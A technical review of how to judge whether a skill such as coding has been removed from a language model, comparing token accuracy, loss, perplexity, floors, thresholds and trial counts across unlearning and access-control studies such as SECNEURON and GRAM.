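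The argument is most convincing when the score is high. If a model still predicts code as well as it did before the restriction, it can still predict code, even if it often refuses to write it. A low score could mean that the model has lost the capability, but a developer can also train a model to predict code poorly, just as they can train it to refuse. Restricting code with SECNEURON lowered the score considerably but not to near zero, so evaluators also have to decide how low a score must be to count as a lost capability.

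### Choices behind the percentage

The formula pools all the tokens in the test set, so long documents count for more. Suppose a model predicts 800 of 900 tokens correctly in one file and 10 of 100 in another. Its pooled accuracy is 810 of 1,000, or 81%, while averaging the accuracies of the two files gives 49%. The pooled figure alone does not show that the model's accuracy on the shorter file was only 10%.

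Both figures are valid: the pooled score is the chance that the model predicts a randomly chosen token correctly, while the average of the per-file scores gives each file equal weight. Averaging suits a test set in which every file is a separate example of the task, but it makes the result sensitive to very short files, where a few tokens can change the percentage a lot. Wang and colleagues use the pooled score. Jang and colleagues compute a score for each passage, but their training passages were all 200 tokens long, and the two methods give the same result when lengths are equal. Pochinkov and Schoots limited each text to 1,000 tokens when they recorded neuron activity, partly to get a more varied sample. A similar cap on test files would keep one very long file from dominating a pooled score.

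The tokenizer also affects the score. For example, suppose a line of code starts with eight spaces, followed by five other tokens, of which the model predicts three correctly. If the tokenizer treats the eight spaces as one token and the model predicts it correctly, the score is four out of six, or 67%. If each space is its own token and the model predicts all eight, the score is eleven out of thirteen, or 85%. The second score is higher because the extra spaces are easy to predict, not because the model knows more about programming.

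Comparing token-level accuracy between different models is unreliable because they can split text into tokens differently. Pochinkov and Schoots found that, before any lasting change to their weights, the 1.3-billion-parameter versions of OPT and Galactica scored 70.5% and 75.3% on code. Galactica may well be better at code, but the two model families use different tokenizers, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap reflects skill. Comparing a restricted model with its unrestricted version avoids this problem, as long as the restriction doesn't change the tokenizer.

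### Accuracy, probability and loss

Top-1 accuracy depends only on which token the model ranks first. Suppose a restriction halves the probability of each of the eight tokens that the model predicted correctly in the example, and spreads the removed probability thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The eight tokens still rank first, so the accuracy is still 73%, and a model that always picks the top token would behave as before. But a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would write this exact function 256 times less often, because the eight halvings multiply.

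Accuracy can also change noticeably when the model has hardly changed. In the example, "return" had a probability of 0.40, and the quotation marks ranked above it might have had 0.45. A small shift in these probabilities would put "return" first and raise the accuracy from 73% to 82%. Over many thousands of tokens, such changes in ranking partly cancel out, unless the restriction pushes most of them in the same direction.

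Top-k accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true token is among the model's $k$ most probable. Pochinkov and Schoots report it for $k = 10$. They also tried skipping the 50 most common tokens in the dataset, to focus on more important abilities. With both changes, their pruning looked slightly more selective. Top-10 accuracy is a more demanding test of whether a capability has been removed, because it doesn't change if a restriction only moves the correct token from first place to fifth.

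Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models*, object that top-1 accuracy gives no credit for a true token in second place, which an attacker could still draw out by sampling many replies. They propose averaging the probability of the true token instead. Loss averages the negative logarithm of the same probability. For $N$ scored tokens,

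$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity. Perplexity, which *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) defines in the same way, contains no information beyond the loss but is easier to picture. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

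For the example function, assuming that "add" ranked below tenth place, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Original model | Eight probabilities halved |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 73% | 73% |
| Top-10 accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| Mean probability of the true token | 73% | 39% |
| Loss | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| Perplexity | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Jang and colleagues may have seen something like this. After they made the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo forget chosen passages, its perplexity on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 18.6 to 26.8, but its results on nine benchmarks did not get worse overall. Based on the benchmark results, they suggest that the unlearning flattened the probabilities without much changing which token came first. Top-1 accuracy on the same Wikipedia text would have settled the question, but they did not report it.

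Loss is more sensitive than accuracy to individual bad predictions, because a single prediction can lower accuracy by at most $1/N$ but can add any amount to the loss. In the original example, the unguessable name "add" accounts for 60% of the total loss. In a restricted model, a few tokens with probabilities close to zero could make the average loss very high even if most of the text remained easy to predict.

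Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, checked whether a few extreme tokens were responsible for a rise in loss. They trained a small model on Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology would collect in a designated part of the network, then set that part to zero. Their main evidence of removal was a higher loss on biology articles. Deleting part of a network can leave relevant tokens with extremely low probabilities for superficial reasons, so they trained a correction to the model's raw token scores before measuring the loss. They then plotted the loss of each token. The increase was spread across many tokens rather than a few extreme ones, which supports their reading that the model had lost knowledge of biology broadly. They still describe loss as a proxy that may not reflect performance on actual tasks.

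Perplexity can also be used to check for collateral damage. *SCALPEL* (2026) removes 24 language abilities one at a time from a small Llama model and reports the model's overall perplexity alongside its accuracy on the removed task. When it targeted language generation, accuracy on the task fell only from 100% to 78%, but perplexity rose from 11 to 51. A developer who restricts programming wants perplexity to rise on code but not on ordinary text. In the largest OPT model Pochinkov and Schoots tested, perplexity rose 64-fold on code and doubled on general text.

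To compare measures of what a model knows, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built a test from 30 models that had trained on a set of facts about invented authors and 30 that had not. A good measure should give higher scores to the models that had seen the facts. Lee, Kim and Jo ran 20 measures through the test. Top-1 token accuracy, under the name Exact Memorization, scored 0.817, and the probability of the true answer scored 0.816. These figures are the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge outscores a randomly chosen model without it, so both measures would rank nearly one pair in five in the wrong order. Lee, Kim and Jo's own measure, which is based on the models' internal activity, scored 0.971.

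Rounding the models' weights to four bits, a common way to save memory, changed accuracy less than probability. This is expected if rounding shifts many probabilities slightly but changes few rankings. All 60 models were small, and the test covered isolated facts, so the near tie between accuracy and probability may not carry over to a skill like programming. An evaluator can report both accuracy and loss with almost no extra computation, since one run of the model provides everything needed for both.

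## Why the score stays high when the ability is gone

A restricted model that can no longer write the short function from the earlier example, which returns the sum of `a` and `b`, might still predict the opening bracket after the name, the comma after the first argument, `b` after the comma, the closing bracket with its colon, and the indented line break. Those are five of the eleven scored tokens. If it missed the rest, including all four tokens of `return a + b`, its token accuracy would be 45%, compared with 73% for the original model. An evaluator might read this as a partial loss, even though the restricted model got every token wrong in the line that computes the sum.

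A score can overstate the remaining ability because any working language model predicts many tokens from general patterns in text. The problem is worse for code, which is so regular that even the unrestricted score starts high.

### What SECNEURON's restricted models scored

Wang and colleagues write that reducing a task's accuracy to zero is almost impossible because language models have a general ability to predict the next token. In their tests, only users with no keys got 0%. Their system, SECNEURON, also encrypts neurons not assigned to any task, and permission for any one task unlocks them. A user with no keys therefore lacks even the neurons that every task relies on. A score of exactly zero suggests a broken model more than a missing skill, since a program that always guessed the most common token would score higher.

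Once a user had permission for at least one task, the locked tasks scored between 22% and 51%. These are the results for Gemma-2-27b:

| Test text | Everything unlocked | This task locked |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 82.0% | 36.7% or 50.8% |
| Health | 54.0% | 21.6% to 28.5% |
| Email | 63.0% | 29.4% |
| Math (physics text) | 86.4% | 47.0% |

Code has two accuracy figures because the result depended on what else was locked. Accuracy was 50.8% for a user without access to code or health, and 36.7% for a user who also lacked access to email. This is probably because neurons shared by code and email stay unlocked for anyone who may use email.

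The abstract puts accuracy on restricted tasks below 25%, but Gemma scores 50.8% on locked code, a task it is supposed to have lost. That is only about three points below the 54.0% it scores on health text, a task it performs normally, with everything unlocked. OPT-6.7b started lower than Gemma on code, at 71.7%, and fell to about 25%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the high remaining code scores mainly to high baseline accuracy. They say that Gemma-2-27b could no longer generate meaningful code, even though its accuracy stayed above 35%. Their evidence is a single example, a prompt that someone might use to create ransomware. The original model wrote code that met the request, while the restricted version produced nothing meaningful. They give no pass rate, which would require running the generated programs. A model that fails one fairly demanding request might still be able to write a ten-line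 sorting function. The example is even weaker evidence about the version that scored 50.8%.

Accuracy also fell on a dataset of malicious code, from 59% to 15%. The abstract describes this as the accuracy of "malicious code generation". But the paper measures next-token accuracy unless it specifies otherwise, so the 15% is probably the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, not the share of attempts that produced working malware. Both figures are well below those for ordinary code, perhaps because malicious files contain less predictable text, such as scrambled names and long encoded strings. If so, 15% on this dataset and 37% on ordinary GitHub files could reflect much the same remaining ability.

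### Prediction by lookup

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built a predictor that only looks things up, so its accuracy indicates how much a predictor can get right without any skill. To guess the next token, it finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in a collection of 360 billion tokens, and checks what came next there. They first removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text, and they counted a prediction as correct if the true token got more than half the probability.

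This lookup was right on 47% of tokens in human-written text, and on more than 75% when it could match at least 15 preceding tokens. A conventional version limited to five-token sequences reached 29%. For comparison, Pochinkov and Schoots report 51% for the unrestricted 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on general text from the same collection, although the tokenizers and samples differ.

Liu and colleagues found that the lookup is good at finishing words that span several tokens, common phrases and the later parts of names, but poor at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name. A model could lose a great deal of knowledge and still correctly predict the tokens that such a lookup can predict.

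The floor on code for a model that has lost the ability to program could be well below 47%, though it would not be zero. The 47% comes from a test that covered many kinds of text, and the lookup could copy familiar functions because the collection behind it includes a good deal of code. A model without coding ability would presumably have less memorized code to draw on.

### Why code is easy to predict

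A programmer who has typed `for(i=0;i<10` will almost certainly continue with `;i++){`. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) use this example in *On the Naturalness of Software* to argue that real programs are mostly simple and repetitive, whatever a programming language allows in theory. They counted how often sequences of tokens occur to train models that predict each token from the few before it, then measured the models' cross-entropy, which is loss expressed in bits. English came out just under 8 bits per token (a perplexity just under 256), and some Java projects came out under 2 bits (a perplexity under 4).

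Some of this could be due to Java's rigid syntax. Hindle and colleagues therefore trained each model on one Java project and tested it on nine others. Cross-entropy was always lower when the training and test text came from the same project, so the models had also learned patterns specific to each project, such as its names and frequent method calls.

That comparison shows that syntax is not the whole explanation, but it cannot show how much syntax contributes, because all ten projects share the same syntax. Rahman (2018), in *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code*, found that separators (such as brackets and semicolons), keywords and operators made up 59% of Java tokens and 53% of Python tokens. In Java, 40% of all two-token sequences ended in a separator. English needed up to 2.9 times as many bits per token as Java with these tokens included, but about 1.5 times as many when they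 and the most common English function words were removed. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, conclude that code without its syntax tokens is only slightly more predictable than English.

Predictable syntax and repeated variable names both raise token accuracy. A model can learn that a bracket follows `while` without knowing what a loop is for, and it can copy a variable name from three lines earlier without knowing what the variable holds.

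White space adds more easy tokens, which these studies left out because they split code into grammatical units and ignored layout. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 100,000 files per language and removed all formatting that does not affect what the program does. The token count fell by 14.7% for Java and 13.2% for both C# and C++, but by only 4.0% for Python, where most line breaks and indentation are part of the syntax.

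Only a minority of tokens are hard to predict, and a token's type does not reliably show whether it is one of them. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) measured the perplexity of individual tokens in 50 methods. In most categories of code structure, it found many tokens with low perplexity and a long tail of hard ones. *EARL* (2025) examined a model's uncertainty while it wrote Verilog, a language for designing hardware. The positions with the least uncertainty were almost all fixed grammar and white space, while those with the most were decisions about what the circuit should do. The word `begin` could fall in either group, depending on its position.

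### Separating easy tokens from hard ones

Suppose that a share $e$ of the tokens in a test are easy and that the model predicts them with accuracy $a_{\text{easy}}$. If its total accuracy is $A$, its accuracy on the remaining tokens must be

$$a_{\text{hard}} = \frac{A - e\,a_{\text{easy}}}{1 - e}$$

If 35% of the tokens in the code test are easy and Gemma-2-27b predicts 95% of those correctly with or without the restriction, the easy tokens contribute about 33 percentage points to both scores. The unrestricted score of 82% then implies 75% accuracy on the other tokens, because $(0.82 - 0.3325)/0.65 = 0.75$. The restricted score of 36.7% implies about 5%. So the total score could fall by only slightly more than half even if the model lost almost all its accuracy on the tokens that require some knowledge of programming.

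Nobody measured the 35% or the 95%, and the result for the restricted model is sensitive to both. This table keeps the 95% and varies the share of easy tokens:

| Share of easy tokens | Hard-token accuracy at 82.0% total | At 50.8% total | At 36.7% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 36% | 17% |
| 30% | 76% | 32% | 12% |
| 35% | 75% | 27% | 5% |
| 38% | 74% | 24% | 1% |

The estimate for the unrestricted model hardly changes, but the estimate for the most restricted model ranges from 1% to 17%. The restriction may also have made the model worse at easy predictions. If the restricted model got only 80% of the easy tokens right, the 5% in the third row would become 13%.

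By contrast, the version that scored 50.8% still predicts roughly a quarter to a third of the hard tokens, or slightly more, under every assumption in the table. That could be enough to write some simple programs, so the claim that the restricted model cannot produce meaningful code may not hold for every combination of permissions.

The same assumptions fail for OPT-6.7b. If 35% of the tokens were easy and the model still got 95% of them right, it would score at least 33%, but it scored about 25%. Either OPT's tokenizer produces fewer easy tokens or, more likely, pruning also made the model worse at predicting brackets and line breaks. In that case, its score is low partly because pruning damaged its handling of code in general.

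### How people do on the same test

A token accuracy of 25% or 37% doesn't imply incompetence in English, since fluent readers score about the same. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people repeatedly guess the next token of ordinary web text. After each guess, the player saw the right answer and moved on, just as a model does in a token accuracy test. Over 18,530 guesses, the players' average accuracy was 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same dataset, and GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, beat every player.

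Practice did not help much. Seven people each guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. The task was hard partly because people do not think in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that are whole words, the gap between people and models became much smaller. They also cite an earlier study in which a group of 50 people predicted 28% of the words in a podcast transcript, while GPT-2 predicted 36%.

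*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that models may win this comparison partly because they store more general knowledge than a person does, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes the models' advantage to long-term and short-term memory that may far exceed a human's. Predicting what an author wrote is therefore a different skill from writing something good, and a person can write well with little skill at prediction.

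The comparison with people is limited because people do not write by guessing another author's next word, whereas a language model produces its text from the same predictions that the test scores. A fall from 82% to 37% in one model is therefore evidence that the model has lost some ability. But an evaluator who saw only the 37% could not tell a disabled model from a competent one facing difficult text.

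### Ways to correct the score

One simple correction is to leave formatting in the test files but skip those tokens when scoring. This is safer than stripping optional white space from the files. Pan and colleagues found that models complete unformatted code about as well as formatted code. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, solved 80.0% of problems with unformatted input and 79.1% with formatted input. But the models kept writing formatted code even when the input was unformatted. In a token accuracy test on stripped files, a model would therefore often predict a line break that had been removed and lose a point for it. In Python, skipping formatting excludes few tokens unless the evaluator also skips the indentation that the syntax requires.

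Pochinkov and Schoots went further in one variant of their test and skipped the 50 most common tokens. Their list for Python contains spaces, line breaks and brackets, but also `def`, `import`, `for`, `in`, `=`, `0` and `1`. Skipping these leaves out some programming decisions, such as whether to write a loop or an assignment, or whether to start a count at 0 or 1. *Entropy Gate* (2026), which describes a method for shortening prompts, notes that `def` is common in code but essential to its structure. Skipping common tokens also leaves in many easy ones, because a variable name may be rare in the whole dataset but appear ten times in one file. The test also needs more text. Pochinkov and Schoots kept sampling until they had 100,000 tokens that were not on the list.

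A more direct approach is to score only the tokens that need the skill. Rathi and Radford did this to test whether filtering had kept medical knowledge out of their models. They took articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and used a language model to discard those that were not medical. They then removed unrelated tokens from the rest before measuring loss. To label individual tokens, they built a method with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

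Labeling tokens like this takes a lot of work, and labeling mistakes can bias the result. Rathi and Radford used the same labeling method to develop the filter for their training data. If the method tends to overlook some kind of medical token, the filter would probably leave those tokens in the training data, and the test would leave them out of the score. The test would then understate the models' medical ability. Rathi and Radford also used other measures, partly because their filtering acts so directly on loss. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and a judge model rated their open-ended answers as far less correct.

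For code, an evaluator could instead select the positions where the unrestricted model is most uncertain, as *EARL* does when it highlights the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each response. This method needs no labels, but it would select arbitrary choices, such as the unguessable name `add` in the example function, as well as ones that require skill.

The last option keeps every token and subtracts a floor $F$ from both scores:

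$$\text{Share of ability remaining} = \frac{A_{\text{restricted}} - F}{A_{\text{baseline}} - F}$$

For Gemma-2-27b with code, health and email locked, a floor of 25% gives $(36.7 - 25)/(82.0 - 25)$, or 21%. A floor of 35% gives 4%. The result depends heavily on the floor, which Wang and colleagues did not measure, and estimating it requires a reference model that lacks the skill.

The formula also assumes that restricting a model leaves its general language skill intact. With a floor of 30%, it would put OPT-6.7b's remaining coding ability at about minus 12%. Remaining ability cannot be negative, so either the floor is too high for that model and test, or the restriction has damaged predictions that a model with no programming ability would get right.

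## How the threshold for a disabled capability is set

A model that has lost a capability still predicts some of the text correctly, so the threshold for calling the capability disabled has to be above zero. Wang and colleagues build the threshold into two conditions. Let $A_t$ be the original model's token accuracy on task $t$, and $A'_t$ the restricted model's. Then they require

$$A'_t < \delta_t \ \text{ for every restricted task}, \qquad A_t - A'_t < \gamma_t \ \text{ for every permitted task}$$

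Here $\delta_t$ is the threshold and $\gamma_t$ is a small tolerance for damage to tasks that should keep working. The developer can set both separately for each task. Wang and colleagues suggest a low threshold for something sensitive, such as health, and a looser one for writing stories. Sensitivity is a good reason to be strict, but the developer also needs to know which scores are achievable. If a model with no medical knowledge would still get 20% of the tokens in a health text right, the developer can only meet a threshold of 10% by damaging the model's general grasp of English.

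The threshold also affects how many tasks SECNEURON can control in one model. Each task needs its own set of neurons whose removal takes accuracy below $\delta_t$. These sets cannot overlap, because shared neurons can stay unlocked. Wang and colleagues found suitable sets of about 15% of the model's neurons per task, so at most six would fit. A stricter threshold requires removing more neurons per task, so fewer tasks fit.

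### What the 40% rule means

Wang and colleagues summarize their results on restricted tasks with one rule: accuracy either falls by more than 40% or ends up below 25% (10% for the OPT models). A fall of 40% could be relative, taking 80% to 48%, or it could mean 40 percentage points, taking 80% to 40%. The difference matters for the five-task results on Gemma-2-27b:

| Locked task | Also locked | Original accuracy | Restricted accuracy | Fall in points | Relative fall |
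|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | nothing | 53.99% | 28.45% | 25.5 | 47% |
| Health | code | 53.99% | 27.76% | 26.2 | 49% |
| Health | math | 53.99% | 27.00% | 27.0 | 50% |
| Health | email, code | 53.99% | 21.64% | 32.4 | 60% |
| Email | health, code | 63.03% | 29.44% | 33.6 | 53% |
| Code | health | 81.99% | 50.75% | 31.2 | 38% |
| Code | health, email | 81.99% | 36.73% | 45.3 | 55% |
| Math | health | 86.35% | 47.03% | 39.3 | 46% |

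If the required 40% fall is relative, seven of the eight results pass. The exception is code, which at 50.75% fails every version of the rule. If the fall is measured in percentage points, only two results pass. When health is the only locked task, for example, its score falls by 25.5 points to 28.45%. That is a relative fall of 47%, which passes, but it is less than 40 points, and the final score is above the fixed cut-off.

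Wang and colleagues probably meant a fall of 40 percentage points, because the 25% cut-off would add nothing if the fall were relative. Any task that starts above 41.7% and ends below 25% has had a relative fall of more than 40%, and all ten of the original accuracies they tabulate for OPT-6.7b and Gemma-2-27b are above 47%. With percentage points, both parts of the rule are useful. Code can fall 40 points from 82%, but health would have to drop to 14%, so health can more realistically meet the rule by falling below 25%.

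The paper states the rule for a model with only two tasks, either code and health or stories and health. The five-task results don't contradict the rule for that setting, but they suggest that it doesn't carry over to more tasks. Apart from the zeros for users with no permissions, OPT-6.7b's lowest score on any locked task in the five-task tests is 21.9%, more than twice the 10% cut-off for OPT, yet the paper describes these restrictions as effective too. One likely reason the scores stay above the cut-off is that with more tasks, a locked task shares more of its neurons with tasks that are still permitted.

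In the five-task tests, Wang and colleagues used the same setting for every task to decide how many neurons to encrypt, then measured the resulting accuracy. They note that a higher setting for code or health could give better results. A developer who had already chosen an accuracy threshold would instead raise the setting until accuracy reached that threshold. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends registering decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy a model, so that nobody can reframe them afterward.

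### Measuring the fall against a floor

A fixed cut-off does not account for how well the model scored before the restriction. A rule based on the fall in percentage points treats a drop from 86% to 46% the same as a drop from 45% to 5%, although the second may be impossible without badly damaging the model. A rule based on the relative fall accounts for the original score but treats zero as the target, which is wrong if a model without the capability would still score 20% or 30%.

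The floor for token accuracy comes from tokens that are easy to predict, so it differs from one kind of text to another. A token accuracy of 25% is far above chance, unlike a score of 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, because a model guessing blindly from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would be right about 0.002% of the time.

Even in multiple choice, the floor can differ from chance if the wrong options are easy to rule out. Proud and Fram dealt with this by measuring it. They edited Qwen3-8B to forget who directed certain films, and tested it by having it rank four candidate directors for each title. They also gave it invented titles, for which it could not have learned a director, and used its accuracy on those as the floor $F$. They then required

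$$\frac{A_{\text{baseline}} - A_{\text{restricted}}}{A_{\text{baseline}} - F} \ge 0.60$$

The left side is the share of the usable range that the model has lost, which equals one minus the share of ability remaining. It is 0 for an unchanged model and 1 for a model that has fallen to the floor. If the floor is zero, it equals the relative fall.

A loss of 60% is a modest target. A model with an original accuracy of 95% and a floor of 25% would meet it by falling to 53%, which is still about twice the chance level. Proud and Fram used the target to compare editing methods that had to stop at a similar point, so it isn't a definition of a disabled capability. A developer worried about a dangerous skill would presumably want a loss much closer to 100%.

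Gemma's results probably meet the 60% target for health, but whether they meet it for code depends on the code floor, which is unmeasured. Health, at 28.45%, meets the target if the floor on health text is above about 11%, which seems likely. Code, at 50.75%, has lost 50% of its usable range if the floor on code is 20%, but 66% if the floor is 35%.

### Converting loss into training time

Loss also needs a threshold, but a rise in loss is harder to interpret than a fall in accuracy. For one kind of text, an increase of 0.1 might undo a small part of the improvement from training, while for another it might undo a large part. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that an unrestricted model needed to reach the same loss.

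They first train the unrestricted model on everything and measure its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. To these points they fit a curve that gives the loss $L$ after $s$ training steps:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

$A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that they fit separately for each subject. Solving for $s$ gives the number of steps at which the unrestricted model reached a given loss $\ell$:

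$$s(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

The compute ratio divides this number for the restricted model by the same number for the fully trained unrestricted model:

$$\text{Compute ratio} = \frac{s(\ell_{\text{restricted}})}{s(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the restricted model predicts the subject as well as the unrestricted one. Ratios above 1 are possible because the curve has no lower limit and the formula works for any positive loss.

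Suppose that $s_0$ is zero, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the unrestricted model finishes with a loss of 2.0. If the restricted model's loss is 2.1, the constant $A$ cancels and the compute ratio is $(2.0/2.1)^{10}$, or 0.61. The 5% rise in loss is therefore equivalent to losing 39% of the training compute. If $\alpha$ were 0.2, the same rise would give a ratio of 0.78. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large amount of compute.

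### A reference model that never saw the subject

Roland and colleagues say that an ideal restricted model would have a compute ratio of 0 on the removed subject, but their experiments show why this would be a poor threshold. They trained small models on Simple Stories, about two million short children's stories written by a language model and sorted into 48 topics. They treated four topics as restricted and filtered some or all of those four out of each model's training data.

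One filtered model had never trained on stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit", yet its compute ratio on them was 0.65. The average across all the filtered models and missing categories was 0.78. An evaluator with a threshold of 0.5 would have wrongly concluded that these models had a capability they were never taught. Their ratios were high because they had learned children's stories in general, and most of these use the same simple words and sentences whatever the topic.

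The models' stories were consistent with this. When a prompt described a boy woken before dawn by a strange whirring sound, the unrestricted model continued with a spaceship and a green alien. A filtered model without the "Alien Encounters" category wrote about a small robot jumping out of a broom. This is only one example, but it illustrates how a model can write a fluent story and still miss the topic.

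The filtered model therefore supplies the floor that the other methods have to assume. It also gives a fair target for a cheaper method such as Roland and colleagues' own, GRAM. GRAM adds small modules to each feed-forward block of the network, one module for each restricted subject. The output of a block is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is a large core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a part is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, both the core and the virology module process the text. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, so most of what the model learns about virology should end up in the module. On general text the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes active too, so that the core works well with or without the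 modules. To remove virology, the developer switches its module off.

On the story data, GRAM averaged 0.77 on the removed categories, compared with 0.78 for filtering, and 0.94 on general stories, compared with 0.96 for filtering. Before any retraining, GRAM was therefore almost indistinguishable on this measure from a model that had never seen the removed categories.

The ratio on removed categories depends heavily on how often auxiliary text updates the core. It was 0.69 when Roland and colleagues never allowed these updates and 0.89 when they always did. General performance also rose, from 0.90 to 0.97. They could also turn a module down gradually instead of switching it off. In a larger model, the ratio on the module's subject rose steadily as they turned the module up, with no obvious break that could serve as a natural threshold, and performance on general text did not change.

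A filtered model is a useful reference only if the filtering worked. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues removed the subject labels from half of the training data, so the filter treated unlabeled papers on virology or nuclear physics as general text. The filtered model had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the restricted subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. An evaluator who used it as the reference would have set a very lenient threshold, because it had learned a good deal about those subjects.

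The reference model should also be about the same size as the model being tested. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the compute ratio of filtered models on the missing subjects fell as the models grew. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, while more of a larger model's improvement comes from learning the subject itself. A threshold taken from a small model would therefore be too lenient for a large one, but training a second full-size model is the expense that methods like GRAM are meant to avoid.

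Scoring only the relevant tokens can reduce this dependence on a reference model. Roland and colleagues compared the loss of individual tokens in three sentences, one each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing the subject from the model raised loss mainly on technical terms such as "fission" and "scission", and barely on ordinary words. They chose the sentences as illustrations, so the pattern may be less clear in other text.

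### Checking the permitted tasks

A restriction can meet any threshold by making the model worse at everything. For example, in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) wanted to stop GPT-2-XL from reproducing passages of its training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model produced 16 tokens of it exactly when given the 16 tokens that open the passage. The original model did this for 5,590 passages.

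They then switched off 729 of the model's 1,200 attention heads, the parts that carry information between positions in the text. When they picked the heads at random, the model reproduced an average of 140 memorized passages, compared with 315 when they picked heads it could do without. Random pruning gave the lower count, but it also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 146.82, while targeted pruning lowered it slightly to 9.16. The randomly pruned model recited less of its training data because it had mostly lost the ability to predict English. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that the memorization count alone is an insufficient measure.

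Their targeted result also needs some caution, because they chose which heads to remove by testing on Wikipedia text and measured the 9.16 on a different portion of the same collection. The pruned model may have kept its skill on that kind of text and lost some elsewhere. A control task is more informative if the developer did not use it to decide what to remove.

Roland and colleagues' story experiments include a similar case. These are average compute ratios for five methods:

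| Method | General stories | Kept categories | Removed categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Adapters added after training | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

DEMix gives each category its own module but has no large core shared between them. It scores by far the lowest on removed categories, but only because it hardly learned to write stories at all. The adapter method also scores below filtering on removed categories. It has probably not "forgotten" them more thoroughly, since its base model never saw them either. More likely, it scores lower because it spent less of its training on general stories, where it is also weaker.

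MaxEnt is an unlearning method meant to make a trained model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. It keeps general performance high, but its value of 0.84 on removed categories is higher than filtering's. The margin of error is about as large as the gap between them, so MaxEnt may have matched filtering on this measure.

The best controls are tasks similar to the restricted one, because collateral damage is most likely there. When Proud and Fram removed Perl, they allowed the share of working programs in Python and in Bash to fall by at most 10 percentage points each, and the loss on general text to rise by at most 0.05, about a 5% rise in perplexity. In their work on film directors, accuracy on the directors the model was meant to remember was allowed to fall by less than three points. These limits ruled out many edits that would otherwise have looked successful. In a separate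 experiment on geography, all 24 edits they tried did too much damage elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues say that permitted tasks stay within 2% of their original accuracy in the two-task setting. With five tasks in Gemma-2-27b, five of the table's twelve results for permitted tasks in partly locked models fall by more than two points. The largest fall is in stories, from 60.08% to 55.95%, when health, email and code are all locked. A developer who needs to restrict three tasks at once may accept a four-point loss, but the strongest restriction on code, which lowered it to 36.73%, came with the most damage to permitted tasks.

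Formatting can also confuse the comparison. Roland and colleagues' material on restricted subjects included academic papers, so a model might do badly on it because it had seen few papers rather than because it didn't know the subject. To prevent this, they put papers on other topics in the general training data and converted them in the same way.

### How many trials rule out a capability

A score below the threshold may also be luck. The simplest case is a test in which each attempt either succeeds or fails, such as asking a restricted model for complete programs and running them. Suppose that none of $n$ programs works. If the model's true success rate were $p$ and the attempts were independent, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

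$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

An evaluator needs 299 attempts, all of them failures, to exclude a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Kaur gives the same figure, and 2,995 for a success rate of 0.1%. After $n$ failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is about $3/n$. If one attempt succeeds, the evaluator needs 473 attempts instead of 299 to exclude a rate of 1%.

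Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the question in their title as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold $p_0$ and tests whether $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials are few enough to conclude that the true success rate is below $p_0$. They apply this test to published evaluations and find that several widely cited reports of a missing capability had too few trials to support their policy claims.

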